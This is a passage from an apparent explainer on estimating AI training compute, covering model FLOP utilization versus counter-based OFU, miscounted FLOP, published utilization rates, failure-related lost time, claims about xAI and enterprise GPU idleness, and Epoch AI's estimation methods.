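For the invented job, the calculation is:

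6 × 70 billion = 4.2e11 FLOP per token for the weights

12 × 80 × 8,192 × 8,192 = 6.4e10 FLOP per token for attention

420,000 × 4.84e11 ÷ (1,024 × 989e12) = 20%

The attention term matters more as samples get longer. In a standard design, the ratio of the attention term to the weights term is T ÷ (6 × width), where T is the sample length in tokens. The attention term is a sixth of the weights term when the sample length equals the width. With samples of 131,072 tokens and a width of 8,192, it would be 2.7 times the weights term.

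T is not always the length of the sample. Developers often pack several short documents into one sample and block attention between them. Beam's developers did this, and attention accounted for only about 2% of the FLOP, so they left out the attention term. An outsider who put the packed length into the formula would overstate Beam's MFU. The formula also counts every pair of tokens, although a language model uses only the pairs in which a token attends to an earlier one.

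The peak also has to match the job's number format, but the code published with *Efficient Parallelization Layouts* lists only an FP16 peak for each chip.

### Reading utilization from the chip

Pedersen and colleagues, the Nvidia engineers who derived the H100's peak, developed a way to measure utilization without counting a model's FLOP. They began after a review of several large clusters inside Nvidia, where training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35–50% that Nvidia considers healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported MFU, so the average probably covers a minority of the work, and the engineers could not see where the rest was losing time.

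Their measure, Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU), needs two readings that every recent Nvidia data-center GPU provides:

**OFU = matrix-unit activity × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)**

The activity reading gives the share of cycles in which the Tensor Cores work. A Tensor Core can do a fixed number of FLOP per cycle, so this share is roughly the FLOP done per cycle divided by the chip's maximum per cycle. Multiplying by the clock ratio corrects for the chip running below the maximum clock speed used to calculate its peak performance. In the invented job, 33% × (1.50 ÷ 1.83) gives 27%.

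The maximum clock in the OFU formula has to be the Tensor Core clock, because using the H100's higher headline clock would make OFU 8% too low. The formula does not include the number format, because the counter records busy cycles the same way in FP8 and BF16. OFU is therefore a share of the peak for whichever format the job uses.

A test in Nvidia's documentation shows why the clock ratio is needed. A program that did only matrix multiplication on an A100 kept the Tensor Cores active for 93% of cycles but reached about 253 TFLOP/s, or 81% of the chip's 312 TFLOP/s peak. The gap between 93% and 81% is consistent with the chip running at about 87% of its maximum clock speed.

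#### The padding correction

OFU counts everything the Tensor Cores do, including the arithmetic on padding zeros. Pedersen and colleagues correct for this by measuring how many FLOP the chip executed and scaling OFU down:

**corrected OFU = OFU × (2 × M × N × K) ÷ FLOP executed**

Here 2 × M × N × K is the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix. The method was tested on 500 multiplications of random size, each run for five minutes, in each of seven combinations of chip and format. The test compared OFU with the true utilization, calculated from the size of the matrices and the time taken.

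| Chip and format | Average error of OFU (points) | Average error after correction (points) | Tests within 2 points after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.90 | 0.06 | 100% |
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 | 99% |
| H100, FP8 | 1.58 | 0.07 | 100% |
| GB200, FP16 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 100% |
| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 | 100% |
| GB200, FP8 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 100% |
| GB200, NVFP4 | 1.21 | 1.15 | 95% |

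The correction removes nearly all the error on the H100 in FP16 and FP8. On the GB200 it changes little outside TF32, and the corrected figure is about one point too low. The engineers think this may come from the overhead of sampling the counters 10,000 times a second.

Production monitoring uses much coarser readings. The chip averages its activity over the collection window but reports its clock speed only at the moment of each reading. In a 50-minute test with one reading every 30 seconds, this added at most 0.22 points of uncertainty.

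The correction requires a profile of each multiplication, so the production figures are uncorrected. They also include any recomputation, which makes OFU closer to HFU than to MFU. Only the people who run a chip can read its counters, so a forecaster cannot calculate OFU for someone else's training run.

### Utilization in Nvidia's own jobs

Pedersen and colleagues compared OFU with reported MFU for 608 training jobs on H100s between August 27 and September 10, 2025. The jobs used from 8 to 5,888 GPUs. Mean MFU was 25.1% and mean OFU 25.0%, but for individual jobs the two differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, and their correlation was 0.53.

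It rose to 0.78 when the engineers dropped 82 jobs whose training software had counted FLOP wrongly. The abstract gives only the higher figure. One in six of the remaining jobs still differed by more than 10 points.

The results for some of the job sizes show how uneven they were:

| GPUs per job | Jobs | Mean reported MFU | Mean gap between MFU and OFU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | 23.8% | 12.2 |
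| 64 | 52 | 23.6% | 2.2 |
| 288 | 65 | 40.1% | 18.0 |
| 512 | 144 | 23.9% | 3.6 |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0% | 4.1 |
| 1,536 | 10 | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0% | 2.6 |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6% | 1.5 |

MFU does not fall steadily as jobs get larger, probably because jobs of different sizes trained different models. The overall mean gives an 8-GPU job the same weight as a 5,888-GPU one. Weighting each job by its number of GPUs lowers the mean to about 23%, and so does leaving out the 288-GPU jobs, many of which have reported MFUs that are too high.

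The two overall means match partly because the overstated MFU of the 288-GPU jobs offsets jobs in which MFU was lower than OFU, as it should be when chips do repeated or padded work. The engineers write that large gaps between the two measures consistently came from wrong FLOP counts in the training software. They document this for the 82 jobs but don't explain the 12-point gap in the 16-GPU jobs.

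One research group at Nvidia, 26 people using the company's own training software, ran all 608 jobs, and Nvidia employees measured the utilization of Nvidia chips. The engineers have an interest in showing that their measure works, but much less in publishing low utilization on their employer's chips, so the averages of 20% and 25% are more credible than high ones would be. The averages may still be too low for forecasts of large training runs, because many of a research group's jobs are experiments, and a company spending months on one large run has more reason to tune it.

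#### A debug setting that cost more than half the speed

Low OFU also led to the discovery of waste unrelated to counting. An Nvidia robotics lab training a model on 256 H100s saw lower OFU than it expected. A detailed trace showed that someone had left a debugging option on in the shared code. The option made PyTorch check every exchange of data between GPUs by sending extra messages through the CPUs while the Tensor Cores sat idle. Removing it raised OFU by a factor of 2.5.

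In this state, the chips' peak performance was unchanged, and their reported occupancy might well have been high. An outsider who estimated the job's compute from the chip count, the duration and a typical utilization would have overstated it by about 2.5 times, with no sign of a problem.

### Miscounted FLOP

A wrong FLOP count can distort MFU, as it did for the 288-GPU jobs. One of them trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion weights and had a reported MFU of 54.27%, which made it look like one of the most efficient jobs at the company. Its OFU was 25.58%. The model compressed each token's data from a width of 2,048 to 512 before passing it to the experts, but the training software counted the experts' work at the full width, which inflated the FLOP count about threefold. The corrected MFU was 18.45%, about seven percentage points below OFU. Repeated or padded work could account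 for that gap.

Mixture-of-experts models are easy to miscount because the MFU formula needs only the weights active for each token. *CCL-Bench 1.0* uses the total weight count if the active count isn't supplied, which would inflate MFU about 18 times for DeepSeek-V3. An MFU above 100% would show that the count was wrong, but a threefold error can still produce a value that is plausible for a well-tuned job.

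The standard formula fits only some of the layer types in a hybrid model. An Nvidia group trained an 8-billion-weight model that combined attention, ordinary fully connected, mixture-of-experts and Mamba layers. The attention term doesn't apply to Mamba layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of comparing every pair of tokens. The software counted every layer as attention plus a fully connected layer and reported 24.51% MFU, against an OFU of 15.56%. After the group wrote a separate count for each layer type, the software reported 17.8–18.0% MFU for later runs of a similar model, within one percentage point of OFU.

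Some disagreements between utilization figures come from definitions. A job training a video-generation model on 256 GB200 GPUs had a reported MFU of 26% and an OFU of 34%. The software had left out recomputation, and adding it raised the reported figure to 33%. MFU normally excludes recomputation, so 26% was the job's MFU and 33% was its HFU, although Pedersen and colleagues describe the change as a fix. Treating 33% as the MFU would overstate the compute the model required by about a quarter.

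*Innata-0* (2026) reports MFU calculated in two ways. Its video model trains on clips that are first compressed by a separate, pretrained network whose weights stay fixed. Counting only the video model's computation gives an MFU of 25.28%. Including the compression step gives 31.04% for the same chips over the same hours.

The time in the denominator can vary too. For runs on Google's TPUs, *CCL-Bench 1.0* divides the FLOP by the time the chip spent running operations that contain FLOP. This excludes time spent waiting between those operations, so the result is higher than an MFU based on total elapsed time.

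MFU is reliable if the developer counts the job's operations correctly. Nvidia monitored a 6,144-GPU run that mixed BF16, FP8 and NVFP4, and calculated MFU from an effective peak for that mix. Over 711 hours, MFU and OFU agreed to within one percentage point on average, and their correlation across the run's 174 jobs was 0.977. Both measures rose when the lab switched to BF16 alone, because throughput held steady while the peak fell.

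### Epoch AI's earlier profiler study

Epoch AI's range of 30% to 75% for single GPUs comes from a much smaller and older experiment. Hobbhahn trained 13 image-recognition networks on one Nvidia P100 through Google Colab, a free service for running code, and estimated utilization in four ways. One method took the FLOP of a forward pass from a counting library, tripled it to include the backward pass, and divided by the training time and the chip's peak performance. The other three used a profiler, which records each operation as the GPU runs it.

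The profiler missed some operations and counted others several times, in one case 16 times. Hobbhahn deleted the duplicates but could not restore the missing operations, and warned that the study might contain further errors. The profiler also counted a multiply-add as two operations, while the library counted it as one, so Hobbhahn halved the profiler's counts to match.

After these fixes, most of the networks had utilization rates between 0.3 and 0.75 with large batches, and the profiler's results were close to those from the counting library. MobileNet and EfficientNet, two networks designed to use few FLOP, were at around 0.04 or lower. Hobbhahn suspected that the profiler had miscounted one of their layer types, but the method that did not use the profiler's FLOP counts also gave low values, so those networks probably do leave most of the chip idle.

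The study measured time on the GPU rather than elapsed time, and Hobbhahn acknowledged that this may miss some overhead. It used one chip, so no time went to exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's 25.1% utilization for the H100 jobs is based on the elapsed time of the training loop and includes both kinds of delay.

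## Choosing a utilization rate for a run that was not measured

Few developers publish the model FLOP utilization (MFU) of their training runs, so an outside estimator usually has to use the rate of a run that looks similar. Published rates for language models range from under 8% to 66% of the BF16 peak, so a poor choice can make an estimate several times too high or too low.

### Published rates

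The fullest recent record is the *Beam Model Technical Report* from the AI company Reflection, which pretrained a mixture-of-experts model on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips. MFU was 21% in steady running and 18% including the slow period after each restart.

Utilization rates are easier to find for older runs. The notes to Latent Space's *The Professor of Outputmaxxing*, a June 2026 podcast episode, list about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-3, 32% for DeepMind's Gopher, 30% for Nvidia and Microsoft's Megatron-Turing NLG and 46% for Google's PaLM. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, gives 55.2% for MegaScale, ByteDance's training system. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3 405B.

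| Model or test | Year | Chip | Number of chips | MFU | Peak used | Restarts included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, steady running | 2026 | GB300 | 6,144 | 21% | BF16 | No |
| Beam, all steps | 2026 | GB300 | 6,144 | 18% | BF16 | Only the slow period afterwards |
| DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia's speed test | 2026 | GB300 | 256 | 66% | BF16 | No |
| University of Maryland test | 2025 | A100 | 512 | 51% | BF16 | No |
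| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | H100 | up to 16,384 | 38–43% | BF16 | No |
| MegaScale, 175 billion weights | 2024 | A100 | 12,288 | 55% | BF16 | No |
| PaLM | 2022 | TPU v4 | 6,144 | 46% | BF16 | No |

None of these rates counts the time when a job had stopped, so lost time needs a separate allowance.

Reflection calculated Beam's utilization rates using a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, which is for a lower-power version of the chip. Nvidia lists the GB300 at 2,500 TFLOP/s, so multiplying Beam's 21% by that figure gives a speed 11% too high.

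Reflection also published enough to check its rates from the other direction. Beam has 23.4 billion active weights, and Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days:

6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion = 3.3e24 FLOP required

6,144 chips × 21.9 days × 2,250e12 FLOP/s = 2.6e25 FLOP at peak

3.3e24 ÷ 2.6e25 = 13%

Reflection's own figures of 18% MFU and 77% goodput multiply to 14%, so the two methods agree to within a tenth. If Reflection had published only the chip count and the dates, Epoch AI's typical utilization range of 30–50% would have given 7.8e24 to 1.3e25 FLOP, which is 2.3 to 3.9 times too high. The top of that range exceeds the EU's 1e25 threshold, but the pretraining run was well below it.

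### What moves the rate

#### Scale and communication

A chip that is waiting for data from other chips does no arithmetic, so MFU tends to fall as developers add chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that exchanging weights and updates adds about 10–15% overhead at 64 GPUs. Splitting a model's layers among four groups of chips adds another 15–25%, since some groups are idle at the start and end of each batch. Job placement matters even more, since scattering a job across random servers in a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower.

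MegaScale still reached 55% utilization on more than 12,000 chips, so a large run need not have a low rate. ByteDance was training an ordinary dense model, which uses every weight for every token, on a system it had built for that purpose.

#### Mixture-of-experts designs

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to the chips that hold its chosen experts and then collects the results. This takes a lot of communication for very little arithmetic. Beam, for example, uses fewer than 5% of its 501 billion weights for each token.

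*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) tested the trade-off by training four mixture-of-experts designs on 64 GPUs. Up to about 1e22 FLOP, a design with 5.6 billion active weights reached a given loss with fewer FLOP than one with 7–8.5 billion. The paper then divided each run's FLOP by its MFU to compare chip time, and the smaller design lost its advantage. A model with unusually few active weights therefore probably ran at a low utilization rate, so applying a dense model's rate to its chip-hours would overstate its compute.

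Non-language models can have much lower utilization still. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured 1.43% on six A800 chips for a model that ranks videos. Such models spend most of their time looking up stored values and do little matrix multiplication.

#### Longer samples

After pretraining, Reflection trained Beam further on selected data with longer samples, a stage it calls midtraining. The median MFU was 13.7% with samples of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with samples of up to 512,000.

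Some of that fall may come from the counting method, because Reflection leaves out the attention term, which grows with document length. An estimator who includes attention in the FLOP count for a run on long documents should use a somewhat higher rate than Reflection's.

#### Number formats

Developers who train in 8-bit or 4-bit formats often still calculate utilization by dividing by the BF16 peak. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) does so for its 8-bit runs to keep its figures comparable. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does the same for 4-bit training, and notes that the result measures training speed, not how busy the 4-bit circuits are. Blackwell's 4-bit peak is four times its BF16 peak, so a 4-bit job could in principle exceed 100% utilization by this measure.

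A rate on this basis is convenient, because multiplying it by the BF16 peak gives the speed that each chip delivered:

| Run | Chip | BF16 peak (TFLOP/s) | MFU | Delivered speed (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaScale | A100 | 312 | 55% | 172 |
| Llama 3 405B | H100 | 989 | 38–43% | 376–425 |
| Beam | GB300 | 2,250 | 21% | 473 |

Peak speed rose by a factor of 2.3 from the H100 to the GB300, but delivered speed rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3. The comparison exaggerates the hardware's part in this shortfall, because Llama 3 is a dense model and Beam is a mixture-of-experts model. After months of tuning, Nvidia reached 1,648 TFLOP/s per chip on the GB300 with DeepSeek-V3, another mixture-of-experts model. Most of the gap between Beam and Nvidia's test therefore comes from the model's design, the number of chips and the software.

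Ordinary losses in the software can go unnoticed. Reflection found that one small routine, which rescales values between layers, was occupying so much of each GPU that it delayed the exchange of data. Replacing it cut the time per step by 10%.

#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model on the results. Some chips generate the attempts while others do the training, and the training chips may have to wait for finished attempts.

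Reflection ran this stage on about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, with 3.9 to 5.4 inference chips for every training chip, so only about 1,600 to 2,100 chips were training. The training chips also used full activation recomputation, which pretraining had not required. Reflection published no MFU for this stage. If the training chips had matched the 13.7% MFU of the shorter midtraining runs, they would have delivered 2–3% of the peak throughput of all 10,500 chips.

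Applying a pretraining rate to every chip in an RL run therefore overestimates the training compute many times over. Including the compute used to generate attempts requires a separate rate for the inference chips.

### Time lost to failures and idle chips

Large runs stop often. *FFTrainer* (2025), which presents a faster way to recover from crashes, calculates that GPU faults alone give a cluster with tens of thousands of GPUs a 91% chance of a breakdown within any three hours. The standard communication software may wait ten minutes before it reports a failure, and reconnecting 2,048 GPUs can take 1,000 seconds.

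| Run | Chips | Period | Recorded stops or failures | Productive time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | 16,384 | 54 days | 419 interruptions | over 90% |
| ByteRobust (ByteDance) | 9,600 | three months | 44,184 failures | 97% |
| Beam pretraining (Reflection) | 6,144 | 21.9 days | 103 recoveries | 77% |
| Beam, last fifth of the steps | 6,144 | 3.4 days | not given separately | 92% |

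The Meta and ByteDance figures come from *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. The failure count for ByteRobust, ByteDance's system for detecting and repairing faults, works out to one every three minutes. Most of those failures can't have stopped a job, or the chips could not have been productive 97% of the time. The companies may also define productive time differently. Reflection counts repeated steps as lost time, and a developer that counted them as productive would report a higher share.

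Meta's run was interrupted every three hours but lost less than 19 minutes to each interruption on average. Reflection's Beam run was interrupted about every five hours and lost about 47 minutes each time, excluding the 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for something else. The median Beam restart took only 9.7 minutes to reach its first new step, so long outages and repeated work must account for much of the rest of the 47 minutes. Several power failures took down every chip at once.

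Adjusted for the number of chips, Beam's run also stopped about 1.75 times as often as Meta's. Reflection concluded that the frequency of interruptions depended more on the cluster than on its software. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of 504 B200s training the Korean model Solar Open, supports this. Over 73 days, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the cases in which operators had to leave a server out of a job. The cluster also had a storage bottleneck that appeared only at about 60 servers, so tests on two to four servers missed it.

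Goodput can improve quickly. It rose from 73% to 92% when Reflection relaunched the job for the last fifth of its steps with several fixes, including better detection of faulty hardware and a different schedule for saving checkpoints. The 92% is close to Meta's figure and fits Nvidia's claim, reported in *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* (Cawley, 2026), that failures and restarts take 10% of a data center's power.

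Chips that no job is using are a separate loss. Anjney Midha, whose company AMP pools computing capacity for AI labs, told Latent Space that Google treats it as an outage when only 95% of its chips are assigned to jobs, and that most single-tenant clusters do worse. This loss affects estimates based on a company's total number of chips, but not those based on a correct count of the chips in one run. Reflection used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for Beam and kept the others as spares for lower-priority work, so counting every GPU in the racks would overstate Beam's chips by an eighth.

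### Does xAI use only a tenth of its capacity?

The claim goes back to an internal memo of April 2026. Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had just become president of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, wrote that the training performance of its computers was "embarrassingly low" and that the company would improve it within two months. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* reported the memo without a percentage. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* put xAI's MFU at about 11% in the preceding weeks, on a fleet of around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, citing a person who had seen the memo's data.

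All 550,000 of xAI's GPUs may have been running at an MFU of 11%. Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* treats the 11% as the share of chips in use, which would leave about 490,000 GPUs idle. The same headline gives rates of 43% and 46% for Meta and Google "from their fleets". Those are the highest rate Meta reported for Llama 3 and Google's rate for PaLM, so they probably describe single training runs from 2024 and 2022.

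Later accounts lowered the figure, which came from weeks of poor utilization at xAI, and extended it to the whole industry. The notes to the Latent Space episode stated that xAI "could be running at sub-10%". Huxiu's *都在说缺算力，90%的AI芯片却被“浪费”了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, attributed that remark to Midha, and its summary stated that frontier labs in general use less than 10% of their GPUs.

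The original 11% utilization rate is fairly credible. Nicolls was writing to staff, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, was preparing to sell shares to the public and had nothing to gain from the leak. As a new president, though, Nicolls had a reason to describe the inherited system as poor, since any later improvement would then look better. A researcher at a rival company called the rate "appallingly low" and told The Information that most competitors find it hard to pass 40%.

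The scope of the 11% figure is less clear. The Information connects it with the idle periods between experiments, which MFU normally excludes. If the memo averaged over the whole fleet, including idle time, restarts and RL, 11% is fairly close to Beam's 13–14% for a single pretraining run with its lost time included. If it describes large training jobs while they were running steadily, xAI was getting about half of Beam's steady rate.

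Old and mismatched equipment may partly explain the 11% utilization rate. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble linking its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis to two other sites more than ten miles away. The building had an aging network and several generations of Nvidia chips. SpaceX has since rented it to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November SpaceX was earning more than half its money from renting computing power to those two companies. The 11% is therefore a poor guide to xAI's later runs and to any run before the spring of 2026, and the size of the fleet no longer shows how many chips xAI has for its own models.

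Midha's figure for the other extreme, 60–70% MFU for the best teams today, needs the same caution. Midha named no run, and AMP's business depends on the idea that most labs waste their chips. No large training run with a published rate reaches 60%. Nvidia's 66% comes from a tuned speed test on 256 chips.

### Do 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle?

This claim appears to start with Cast AI, a company that sells software for cutting cloud bills. Its president, Laurent Gil, announced in April 2026 that "95% of GPU capacity is doing nothing." He was referring to the capacity left over after the 5% average GPU utilization in Cast AI's *State of Kubernetes Optimization Report*. By June, *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (Sherman, 2026), an opinion piece, had the same number in its title.

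Cast AI collected the data from clusters at Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run on Kubernetes, a common system for assigning programs to servers. The GPU data cover January 2025 to April 2026. Knowles (2026), in *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters*, reports that the sample was 23,000 clusters and that organizations had assigned about 20 times more GPU capacity than they were actively using.

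The 5% probably measures how busy the GPUs were on average, so it doesn't imply that 95% of them were idle. Every GPU in the sample could have been busy 5% of the time. Many of these clusters probably serve finished models to a company's own users, and GPUs that get no requests overnight lower the average.

Cast AI measured its customers' clusters before they switched on its automation, so the sample consists of companies that were looking for help with waste. Cast AI also sells a product to reduce that waste. Sheinberg and colleagues, who had no product to sell, found a considerably higher average of 29% on Princeton's research cluster, even with a stricter counter. The 5% may well be accurate for Cast AI's sample, but it has no bearing on a months-long training run at an AI company, where thousands of chips work on one job around the clock, so it should not be used in a training compute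 estimate.

### Recommended ranges

The ranges below are for language models unless marked otherwise in the table. They are shares of the dense BF16 peak, whatever format the job ran in, and exclude time when the job was stopped.

| Type of run | Chips | MFU to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, dense model | A100, TPU v4 | 40–55% |
| Pretraining, dense model | H100 | 35–45% |
| Pretraining, mixture-of-experts | H100 | 20–35% |
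| Pretraining, mixture-of-experts | B200, GB200, GB300 | 15–35% |
| Pretraining, mixture-of-experts, heavily tuned, 8-bit or lower | GB200, GB300 | 25–50% |
| Further training on very long samples | GB300 | 7–15% |
| RL, training chips only | GB300 | 5–12% |
| Recommendation models | Any | 1–5% |

The ranges for dense models rest on several large runs and are the safest. PaLM and MegaScale cover most of the range for the A100 and TPU v4, although Megatron-Turing NLG reached only 30% utilization on A100s in 2021, and a developer without a comparable engineering team could easily have done the same. The H100 range is Llama 3's, widened slightly at both ends.

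There is less evidence for mixture-of-experts models. On the H100, Nvidia's own research jobs of all kinds averaged 25%, and one mixture-of-experts job came out at 18% after a correction to its FLOP count. On Blackwell chips, the lower range starts just below Beam's rate. Its upper end allows for developers who have had longer to tune their software than Reflection, which is releasing its first open-weight model. The row for heavily tuned runs starts from Nvidia's results on DeepSeek-V3, which rose from 24% of the BF16 peak on the GB200 to 66% on the GB300, and subtracts a margin because a real run uses many more chips. That row suits only a developer known to train in low precision and employ a large performance team.

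The RL row is a guess based on Beam's midtraining rates, lowered to account for the recomputed forward passes and time spent waiting for data. It applies only to the training chips, which were about a fifth of the total in Reflection's run.

For Rubin, a reasonable assumption is 10–25% of the FP8 peak, or about 1.8 to 4.4 PFLOP/s per GPU. A share of the BF16 peak would not be very informative, because Rubin's FP8 peak is more than four times as high. Beam's steady rate is equivalent to about 10% of the GB300's FP8 peak, and Nvidia's best result on that chip is 33%.

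An experienced developer on an established cluster probably spends 90–95% of a run's calendar time on productive training, as Meta and ByteDance did. On a new cluster, or with a new generation of chip, 75–85% is more likely. The estimator should apply this factor if the compute figure is the number of chips multiplied by the calendar length of the run, but not if the developer has published only the chip-hours of productive training.

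## Estimating how much compute trained a model

When a developer has not published a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it by one of three methods. It prefers to count the operations that the model's design and training data require. If the developer has not disclosed enough for that, Epoch AI multiplies chip time by peak speed and an assumed utilization. If the hardware is also undisclosed, it infers the compute from the model's benchmark scores.

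### What belongs in the total

Anyone estimating training compute first has to decide which work to include. Epoch AI includes pretraining and the training of any earlier model that the developer built on. It records fine-tuning in a separate column.

Companies now often build one release on another. In the backslashN thread, Nesov suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic both continue pretraining a base model after its first release and release later versions from it. Each later version's entry would then include the compute of the earlier ones, so adding up the entries for a family of models would overstate how much compute the company used.

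A count of pretraining operations leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL). Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that RL for o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, probably used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining GPT-4o. But RL compute had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining.

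Reflection's Beam gives a sense of how much compute RL can add. The company used 1,600 to 2,100 chips for RL training over four weeks. If they matched the 13.7% MFU of Beam's shorter midtraining runs, they did 1.2e24 to 1.6e24 FLOP of training work, or 36–47% of the 3.3e24 FLOP that pretraining required. This estimate excludes the work of the chips that generated the attempts.

### Counting operations

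For a language model, training compute is 6 FLOP × active weights × tokens processed, with each token counted again every time the developer passes over the data. According to Epoch AI, the factor of 6 is too low for very small batches, because the chips update the weights more often and the backward pass then takes about three times the compute of the forward pass instead of twice.

The rule fails for networks that reuse their weights. An image network slides the same small filter across the whole picture, so it does far more arithmetic per weight than a language model. Epoch AI therefore starts from the number of connections, which works for both kinds of network.

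Counting can go badly wrong even in expert hands. One worked example in Epoch AI's 2022 guide is an invented network that reads sequences of 400 × 400 images through 16 filters, each 5 × 5 pixels and five channels deep. The filters produce a 200 × 200 output, so the work per image is:

2 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 200 × 200 × 16 = 1.6e8 FLOP

The guide uses the size of the image where it should use the size of the filter and gets 1.0e12 FLOP per image, 6,400 times the correct figure. The rest of the network needs only 1.3e9 FLOP per image, so the guide's total of 7.9e18 FLOP is about 700 times too high. The formula table on Epoch AI's current page has the same error. Language models have no such filters, so the error doesn't affect them, but anyone using the table for an image network should check the result against the chip time.

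### Multiplying chip time by speed

In 2022 Epoch AI recommended assuming a utilization of 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. Its evidence at the time ranged from 10%, a subjective estimate for projects that make little effort to optimize, to 75%, the highest rate in its own single-GPU tests. The highest rate it cited for a large distributed system was 62%, at Google. Epoch AI now gives 30–50% as the typical range for large runs, though that is too high for many recent mixture-of-experts runs. When a developer doesn't report a rate, Epoch AI looks for comparable models from the same period.

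The other inputs have defaults too. If the developer did not state the number format, Epoch AI assumes FP32 for models from before 2019 and the fastest suitable format for large corporate models after that. For academic models, the 2022 guide suggests assuming the software's default. Its writers had asked a few PhD students, who mostly said they pressed the train button and waited.

If the developer did not name the chip, the guide substitutes the average peak speed of the hardware in that year's papers, drawn from 35 publications. The FP16 average for 2019 and 2020 is 420 TFLOP/s, more than any single chip of the time could reach. It matches the speed Google advertised for a board of four TPU v3 chips, so an estimator who applied it to one chip would get a result more than three times too high.

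### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

This method treats a model's test scores as a sign of the compute behind it. Epoch AI works through these steps:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the unknown model's score, and read off the compute.
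4. Combine the readings, and test the method by leaving some scores out and predicting them.
5. Adjust the result for anything known about the developer's chips.

The estimate is the compute that a typical model in the comparison group would have needed. A developer with better methods needs less, so the estimate for its model is too high. To limit this error, Epoch AI compares models of similar efficiency. For leading models from 2024, it fitted the curves only to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also flags these estimates in its database, because using them to study how benchmark scores depend on compute would be circular.

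Methods improve quickly enough to make an old comparison group misleading. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han measured the improvement in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) by training small models with each year's public recipes and data. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. A comparison group two years out of date would then make an estimate 3.5 times too high. The experiment stopped at 1e19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the compute used for a frontier model, so the rate at full scale could be quite different.

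RL adds another distortion because it can raise scores a lot with little compute. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on an article by Anthropic's Jared Kaplan that published the company's loss figures, gives these numbers for OpenAI's models. The score is Anthropic's index of results on many benchmarks, and a lower loss is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
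|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Estimating training compute from a curve of benchmark score against compute would place GPT-4.5 below o1 and o3, although its pretraining clearly used more compute than theirs. The estimate for o1 would also be far higher than for GPT-4o, when their training compute probably differed by less than 10%.

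Loss would be a better clue to pretraining compute, but outsiders can't yet use it to compare companies. OpenAI and Anthropic measure it on different data, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out, so losses of 0.237 at Anthropic and 0.761 at OpenAI don't show which company used more compute. Even within one company, loss also falls when the data or the model's design improves.

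### Epoch AI's confidence bands

Epoch AI gives each entry one of three labels. Each label represents a 90% confidence interval, so about one true value in ten should fall outside its interval.

| Label | Band | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within 3× either way | The developer reported the total or every input, or only utilization is missing |
| Likely | Within 10× | Several details are ambiguous, as with MedBERT's unstated number format |
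| Speculative | Within 31× | Chips and training time are themselves guesses, as with GPT-4 |

A "Confident" compute figure of 1e25 allows anything from 3.3e24 to 3e25, and a "Speculative" one allows an almost thousandfold range. The label describes the least certain of three fields: compute, number of weights and dataset size. A model can therefore be labeled "Speculative" because its dataset size is unknown, even though its developer published the compute.

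The "Confident" label can overstate an estimate's accuracy when only utilization is missing. For Beam, assuming the usual 30–50% utilization produced compute estimates up to 3.9 times the true figure, which is outside the label's band.

### DeepSeek-V3 calculated both ways

DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 to estimate its training compute both by counting operations and from chip time. Its technical report gives 37 billion active weights, 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.664 million H800 chip-hours for pretraining. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips but the same BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s.

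6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3e24 FLOP required

2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989e12 FLOP/s = 9.5e24 FLOP at the BF16 peak

3.3e24 ÷ 9.5e24 = 35%

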